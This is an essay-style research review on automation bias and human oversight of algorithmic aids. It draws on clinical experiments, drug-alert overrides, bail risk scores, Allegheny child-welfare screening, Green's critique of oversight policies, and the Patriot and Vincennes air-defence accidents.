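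The same test gave clearer results with people who were better at the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52 per cent. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the predicted rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

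These rates seem to include people who had no correct answer to give up because their first answer was wrong. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, roughly 11 per cent of the cadets who began with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 35 per cent of the civilians. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than in the published figures.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but say they cannot prove it. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets may also have tried harder, since they expect to use such systems in their careers, and they took the survey three years after the civilians. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the source was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described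 it as extensively tested. The description made little difference to the civilians.

### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Professional skill only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

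| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but still missed over half. Some of the gap between the columns may exist because correct suggestions helped, rather than because wrong ones did harm. The radiologists would have needed to rate the same mammograms unaided to separate the two effects.

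*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes joint activity testing, which measures how people perform when the aid does well, moderately and badly, instead of averaging over all cases. In the tests it describes, some 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

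The nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better than they had unaided when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading. The score measures how well nurses distinguished emergencies from other cases, so a fall of 100 per cent means they did not distinguish them at all, and a larger fall means they were more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

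Some of the misleading predictions concerned cases that nurses found easy without help. Follow-up analysis suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when the program was wrong, not that they were lazy or deliberately left the decision to it. Its predictions also seemed to change how they thought about the patient. This is hard to reconcile with theories that attribute automation bias purely to a lack of checking, since a nurse may examine the chart carefully and still interpret an ambiguous sign in light of the prediction.

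Fluent language models might be especially persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group that received advice with serious errors in three cases scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group that received sound advice.

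Twenty hours of training were not enough to protect physicians in the trial from bad advice. The newsletter AI-Rx concluded that the solution was better system design, not better education. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

### When the aid improves

If people check less as an aid gets better, its remaining errors are more likely to get through. The overall result depends on both rates. The share of all cases that end in an uncaught error is (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), where *a* is the aid's accuracy and *c* the operator's catch rate. These invented figures show what can happen over 1,000 cases:

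| Accuracy | Catch rate | Errors by the aid | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 92% | 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 98% | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Raising accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent reduces uncaught errors from 5 per cent of cases to 1.6 per cent, even though operators now miss 80 per cent of the aid's errors instead of half. Any aid that is more than 95 per cent accurate would leave fewer uncaught errors than the original arrangement even if nobody checked it. A small improvement is dangerous if operators mistake it for a large one. At 92 per cent accuracy, they would have to catch at least 37.5 per cent of errors to do as well as before.

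There is better evidence that catch rates fall than there is for how far they fall. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that operators see fewer reminders of a better aid's faults. An operator who handles 20 cases a day would catch an error about once a day with the first aid in the table, but only once every 12 or 13 days with the third.

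A low catch rate becomes dangerous if the aid is used outside its envelope. Suppose the hospital uses the 98 per cent aid on a new group of patients, for whom it is only 90 per cent accurate. Until the staff notice the drop, they will probably keep catching about 20 per cent of its errors, so 80 cases in 1,000 will have an uncaught error. With the original aid, whose users were more suspicious, the number was 50.

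The fall in the catch rate can also mislead investigators. An investigator who examined only the errors of the 98 per cent aid would find that staff had accepted four out of five of them, and might conclude that the staff had become careless, even though only a third as many errors went uncaught as before.

### Remedies and their costs

Asking operators to decide before they see the advice gives them an answer to defend, but in both aircraft surveys, where participants answered first, some still switched to wrong advice. Neither survey included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not measure how much the order helps. Deciding first also requires operators to do the whole task unaided in every case. This removes most of the time saving from the aid, and air-defence crews may not have the extra time. Because people may stick to a first guess, the method also risks making operators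 override correct advice more often.

Warning people about automation bias can reduce how often they follow wrong advice. In a second experiment with the same flight simulator, Skitka divided 144 students into three training groups. The first group learned that they could check the monitor's instructions, and followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. The second learned that they must check every instruction, and followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The third also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. The explanation took little effort, but it did not reduce omission errors. Avoiding those requires operators to stay vigilant when the monitor gives them no instruction to check.

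Practice with known failures works better than a warning because trainees see the aid go wrong. Experiencing a failure affects later checking more strongly than a run of successes does, but a good aid rarely fails in ordinary use, so trainers have to build failures into the training and repeat it before the effect wears off. Practice prepares people best for failures that trainers already know about. Nobody at Tyler could have trained operators to recognise an overdose that the console displayed as an underdose. Parasuraman and Manzey were pessimistic about training in general and found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Skitka's results support the milder conclusion that training can reduce some of these errors but not eliminate them.

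Telling operators that they are accountable may not change what they do. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights with automation failures and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this might be because conscientious pilots do both anyway. Threatening to punish operators after an accident is therefore a doubtful remedy, and it could discourage them from reporting errors.

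Some of these pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. An investigator who relies on a pilot's honest recollection may therefore blame an error on a display that was correct.

Adding a second person is expensive and can achieve little. Skitka's second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did not do significantly better on either kind of error. If each person had missed about 30 per cent of unannounced events independently, both members of a pair would have missed only about 9 per cent of them. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. The result supports the European rule that two people must confirm certain identifications separately, because people who share a screen and a task may make the same mistake.

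Reminders are easier to add, but they were no more effective in this experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference. This is a discouraging sign for the approval prompts that many AI agents now show their users. A reminder that appears every time gives the operator no information about which instruction is wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In the nursing tests, adding notes on the patient's vital signs to the predictions made no significant difference. Explanations take time to read, and a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis can make it harder to reject. They are most likely to help when they make the answer easier to check, for instance by pointing to the part of a scan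 that supports it. The same review finds that people defer more when advice is hard to verify.

Showing people how far to trust each piece of advice has produced better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on each would be about 15 points.

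Qazi and colleagues calculated the score by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families, rather than using ChatGPT's own estimate of its confidence, so physicians were in effect getting a second opinion about the advice. That may be why it worked, since a model that makes a mistake may also be confident in it. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

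This remedy requires three more model ratings per case and a little of the physician's time. Its benefits outside the trial depend on how often the other models detect an error. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, and models trained on similar data may be more likely to make the same mistake when an error arises naturally. In that case the light would turn green for wrong advice, and physicians who had learned to rely on the light would have even less reason to check.

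## Why people reject good advice

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alarm program flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the other patients. Staff hear 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14 per cent of the alarms are right. A nurse who answers every alarm visits about seven patients for each one who has sepsis.

The program looks much better when measured over all 1,000 patients. It is right about 898 of them, mostly because it correctly gives no alarm for 882. Most of its alarms are wrong because sepsis is rare. If 200 of the patients had sepsis, the same program would give 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be right. To make half the alarms right on the original ward, the makers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

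Staff would override 86 per cent of the alarms if they answered every true one and ignored every false one. They would have the same override rate if they ignored 86 per cent of all alarms at random, but they would then miss about 14 of the 16 patients. The rate proves that staff ignored true alarms only when it is above 86 per cent. At 95 per cent, for example, they must have ignored at least ten true alarms. Much of a high override rate therefore comes from the device, or from the threshold the hospital chose for it.

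False alarms can also cause staff to ignore true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2023) warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss an alert before considering it.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and risky doses or combinations of drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions in 2020. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that clinicians in primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60 per cent of 24,849 such warnings. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*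 reports lower rates of 22 to 29 per cent for a sample of 46,212 medication alerts, compared with 49 to 96 per cent in other recent studies.

Some overrides are not rejections of the advice. In Medina, the doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 per cent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 per cent). *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, but in 650 of those cases they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some probably meant it, and others may have picked the quickest way to close the alert.

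Reviewers have to read patients' records to judge whether an override was justified. In the Harvard practices, they examined 496 overrides and considered 68 per cent appropriate. If that share held for all roughly 14,900 overrides, about 4,700 would have been wrong. The clinicians' keep rate, the share of correct advice they followed, would then be at most about two thirds, even if every alert they accepted was correct. But the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and their colleagues may have chosen better.

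Wrongly overriding an alert can harm patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study that found 16.5 potential or definite drug injuries per 100 unjustified overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 justified ones. Even so, roughly five in six unjustified overrides had no recorded ill effect, so a doctor who wrongly overrides an alert will usually see no harm.

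Doctors may also override an alert because they know something about the patient that the alert does not take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60 per cent of these alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but 4 per cent when they had not. The doctors presumably took earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug. That is sensible but not conclusive, because a patient who was fine after a week on a painkiller may still be harmed by a year on it.

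### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

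A judge might override a score because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second kind of override depends on her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been rearrested.

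Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges had released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released them all.

On this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. The overrides by judges who did worse raised the average rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

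The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overweighted an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

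Letting only the best judges override the score would be hard, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The best judges also had similar backgrounds and experience to their colleagues, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. The comparison assumes that judges care only about misconduct before trial, as the city's law requires. Counting only missed court dates or only new arrests gave similar results.

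Human judgement looked better in the Dane County bail trial. In the 1,891 cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the score's recommendations were usually harsher than the judge's decisions when the two differed. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to more needless demands for cash bail, without clearly reducing the number of released people who then committed crimes.

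These results conflict less than they seem. The Dane County comparison used the threshold that came with the score, so a threshold that was too strict counted against the score. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by matching release rates. A score can therefore be good at ranking defendants and still give bad advice about whom to detain. The Dane County results also come from a single judge, who might have been among the skilled 10 per cent in the other city.

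Even a better policy for using the Dane County score would have achieved little. The best rule the researchers found, showing the score only for defendants with many risk factors, would have prevented about one wrong decision in every 100 cases.

In their 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find that judges often override the scores, and they find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, judges paid less attention to a sentencing score over time.

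The gains look much larger in simulations. One study in the review estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates and new offences by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 42 per cent without increasing either. The judges in that study had released people with a 75 per cent risk of misconduct almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. They seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge, and so released high-risk defendants accused of something minor. Judges would lose some of these gains by overriding the algorithm, but the gains are hard to compare with results from real courts that used simpler scores.

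People may also override advice because they have a different aim, especially in sentencing, where judges may consider more than the risk of another crime. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how Virginia's risk score would have lengthened sentences for young people if judges had followed it. Youth predicts reoffending, but it is also a traditional reason for mercy, so a judge who ignored the score may have agreed with its prediction. Discretion worked less well in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial gaps in release widened.

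### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Screeners at the child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate after reports of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records. When the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the program marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but a screener can still decline it if a supervisor approves.

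For some time a technical fault fed wrong data into the program, so it displayed some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether screeners could recognise bad advice. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the program marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake.

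That difference is fairly small, and screeners still followed most of the mistaken marks. They did better when the fault made the risk look too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. After these investigations, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the others, so the screeners seem to have chosen well.

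The screeners took the program's scores into account. After it arrived, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still consult the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. The screeners had also learned to do the job before the program existed.

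That second advantage may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without the scores. The newer staff did not necessarily make more mistakes, because the scores are usually informative, but they may be less able to notice another technical fault.

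Screeners also narrowed a racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with a policy of investigating every child the program rated high-risk. The county then supplied better data, which the same team analysed in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

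| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Program alone: racial gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with program: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Screeners with program: racial gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Program alone: accuracy | 51.0% | 48.4% |
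| Screeners with program: accuracy | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race still held after the correction, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the program or the screeners were more accurate. They also doubt that the measure is fair to the screeners, because it scores them on the outcomes the program was built to predict, and the screeners had a different goal.

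The program's racial gap was larger than the screeners' partly because of the threshold. In the corrected data, the program alone would have investigated about 59 per cent of Black and white children combined, while the screeners investigated about 47 per cent. Investigating only the cases marked mandatory would have led to a far lower rate and a gap of 11.7 points. At the screeners' rate, the program's gap would therefore probably have been around 15 points, still about twice theirs.

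A smaller gap is not necessarily better, since some groups of children may be in greater danger than others. But Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the program also reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals from home, probably without making either Black or white children worse off. On that evidence, the screeners and the program together were fairer than either would have been alone.

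### People and AI together

The Allegheny result was unusual compared with earlier research. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do well when people were better at the task than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so the average is weak evidence about current systems, though the link between relative skill and combined performance may still hold.

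Trials with doctors in 2025 and 2026 mostly do not address whether doctors improve on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists does not show this, and neither do the two trials in which physicians received flawed advice from ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT trials, the advice also contained deliberate serious errors in half of the cases, far more than a good aid would make, which made scepticism look more useful than it may be in practice.

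Child protection provides better evidence that combining human judgement with a risk score can work. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another American county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate, and they could consult a risk score for a randomly selected group of families. Children in that group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

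With the score, the teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed but not more of the high-scoring children, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The score also predicted risk, whereas the teams needed to know where an investigation would make a difference. If the agency has just visited a high-risk child's family, another visit might achieve nothing. Declining to investigate would then look like a wrong override, even if it was the right decision.

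The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have. That conclusion is less certain than the drop in injuries, which the trial measured directly by comparing randomly assigned groups.

Experts may also largely ignore a score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. The models put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models,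 but officers whose decisions hardly respond to a score cannot gain much from a good one.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many laws let governments use algorithms for important decisions only if a person oversees them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

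Green argues that policies that require human oversight depend on abilities that most people lack. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking. Giving that person real discretion doesn't fix this, because people are bad at judging which advice is wrong. They accept errors, as London police did when they judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. They also reject good advice, as American judges often do when a risk score favors release. Policies that require "meaningful" oversight don't define it, and mostly require things that people already have or that are very hard to achieve.

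He adds that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it reassures the public that a doubtful algorithm is safe. It also lets vendors and agencies blame junior staff, who become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The main reply is that operators sometimes have information that the aid lacks. The Allegheny screeners had the caller's account and the correct records, and a minority of bail judges made good use of details missing from the score. Green mentions the Allegheny finding but treats it as an exception to a large body of evidence. Much of that evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which participants had little or no information beyond what the algorithm used, so it is a poor test of whether an experienced screener can add anything.

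Green's argument still holds if some operators succeed, as long as a legislature cannot assume that operators will. The bail study supports him on this. All 62 judges had the same power to override, but only about six seem to have used it well.

His proposed remedy, which neither bans algorithms nor leaves them unsupervised, is also compatible with the Allegheny evidence. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. But nobody can measure how well people oversee an algorithm until they have used it, so a sensible version of the rule would permit a limited trial first, like the one Grimon and Mills ran.

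### Information, feedback and incentives

Whether discretion helps depends first on what the operator knows. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts the algorithm did not use, but much less information than a social worker can get from a detailed allegation and a family's file. The operator's knowledge may matter in medicine too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

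Extra information is not enough, because the weaker judges had it too. People also need feedback to learn which facts matter, and bail judges get very little. They may hear when a released defendant commits a crime, but they never learn whether a detained one would have behaved well. Occasional bad news can even make their decisions worse. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, and their accuracy did not detectably improve.

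Regular figures on all of a judge's overrides would be more useful than a few memorable cases. Because results for one judge are so imprecise, a court might have to combine several years of decisions or report on its judges as a group. Hospitals could provide such feedback more easily, since they can review a sample of overridden alerts and tell doctors which alerts were correct.

Incentives can change decisions even when an operator learns nothing new from the advice. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges having less to fear if someone they release on an algorithm's advice commits a crime. An organisation that fields an aid can therefore change how often operators override it by changing who takes the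 blame, without making the aid or the operators more accurate.

Making overrides harder has a similar effect, and it discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory mark, which may help explain why they investigated 57 per cent of the cases the program marked by mistake. Fear of the opposite error can outweigh even correct information. This may have happened to the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, who shot down an airliner in 1988 believing they were under attack, although their ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing.

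## Air-defence crews that shot down friendly and civilian aircraft

In 2003 American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake to the *Vincennes* crew by accepting false threat reports from their computers, and three airmen died. In 2024 the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* relied on partly failing equipment and shot down a fighter from their own navy.

### Automatic and semi-automatic engagement

Crews can set Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system to do more or less of the work by themselves. Kahn and colleagues match the settings as follows:

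| What the computer does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects, while a person identifies them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels each object friend, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification "doctrines" |
| Picks out threats, while a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

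Both systems label objects partly by IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery or ship sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code.

The firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode was reportedly adapted from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the 2003 accidents, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer at the main contractor told him this. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because they had built it for nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Its automatic mode also gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement once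 it has begun.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war, and by 2002 it had made automatic mode the default.

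Hawley had argued against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 accidents, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". That description is generous, since Hawley himself says his profession is good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but weak at predicting when or how often.

### Patriot, 2003

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

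The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), these criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq.

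The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. It is unclear how long they could have waited, because the British inquiry gives them about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives them less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Ten seconds would have let the crew do little except accept or reject the label, though in a minute they might have been able to ask another unit about the track.

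The Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats instead of false alarms. They were also badly informed because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may be why they had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

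The Tornado also had a fault. Its IFF had passed a ground check before the flight, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The pilot and navigator could have followed a procedure for flying without IFF if they had known they needed to.

The British board named eight contributory factors, including the missile classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the aircraft's route. It did not list a mistake by the battery's crew. If the accident required all eight factors, correcting any one would have prevented it, and averaging over every order in which they could be corrected gives each factor one eighth of the responsibility. That share depends on how the board grouped the factors. It counted firing doctrine and crew training as one, and listing them separately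 would reduce every share to one ninth. The board was also surer of some factors than of others. It concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the shot, but only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders improvised a way to check targets again before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then a computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would fire automatically as soon as a launcher was ready. One battery fired, and the interceptor's own radar seeker, searching for the missile, picked up the F/A-18 instead.

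An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight and doubted that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. The officer did misunderstand the state of his system. But the same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, and commanders had set up a safeguard against firing that would be removed by an order a careful officer might give just to get ready.

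Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. This account fits the Tornado shootdown, where the crew chose to engage, better than the F/A-18 shootdown.

Operational tests had shown the Army before the war that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that warnings about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would correct the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

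The general who commissioned Hawley's study was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team agreed that automation bias had played a part, but traced it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley therefore warned against blaming the operators too much. A human-factors specialist himself, he also criticised his own profession. His team reviewed 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they had concentrated on matters such as controls and displays while the operator's job changed from firing the weapon to supervising a computer.

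Trusting the computer also had benefits. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. More sceptical crews might have saved the Tornado, but they might also have let a missile through.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Airbus was 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

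Aegis recorded everything its radar tracked, and the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the tapes showed the plane climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside a civilian air corridor, with its transponder sending the kind of code airliners use. Identifying the type of aircraft was the crew's job. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the investigation that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to do this. Kahn and colleagues overstate the system's abilities when they write that it identified the plane as civilian.

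The crew decided that the plane was an F-14 fighter because of a misread IFF signal. A sailor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF display accepted replies only from an area that he had to move separately by hand, and he left that area over the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the display probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer never linked that code to the airliner.

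When the plane was between 15 and 12 miles away, another sailor began reporting that it was descending, though his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The investigation also considered a simpler explanation, that the sailor may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking the readout in front of him.

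The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and a climbing aircraft at that distance could still have attacked. He also thought the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much as he treated a supposed F-14, so by his reasoning almost none of the crew's errors made a difference.

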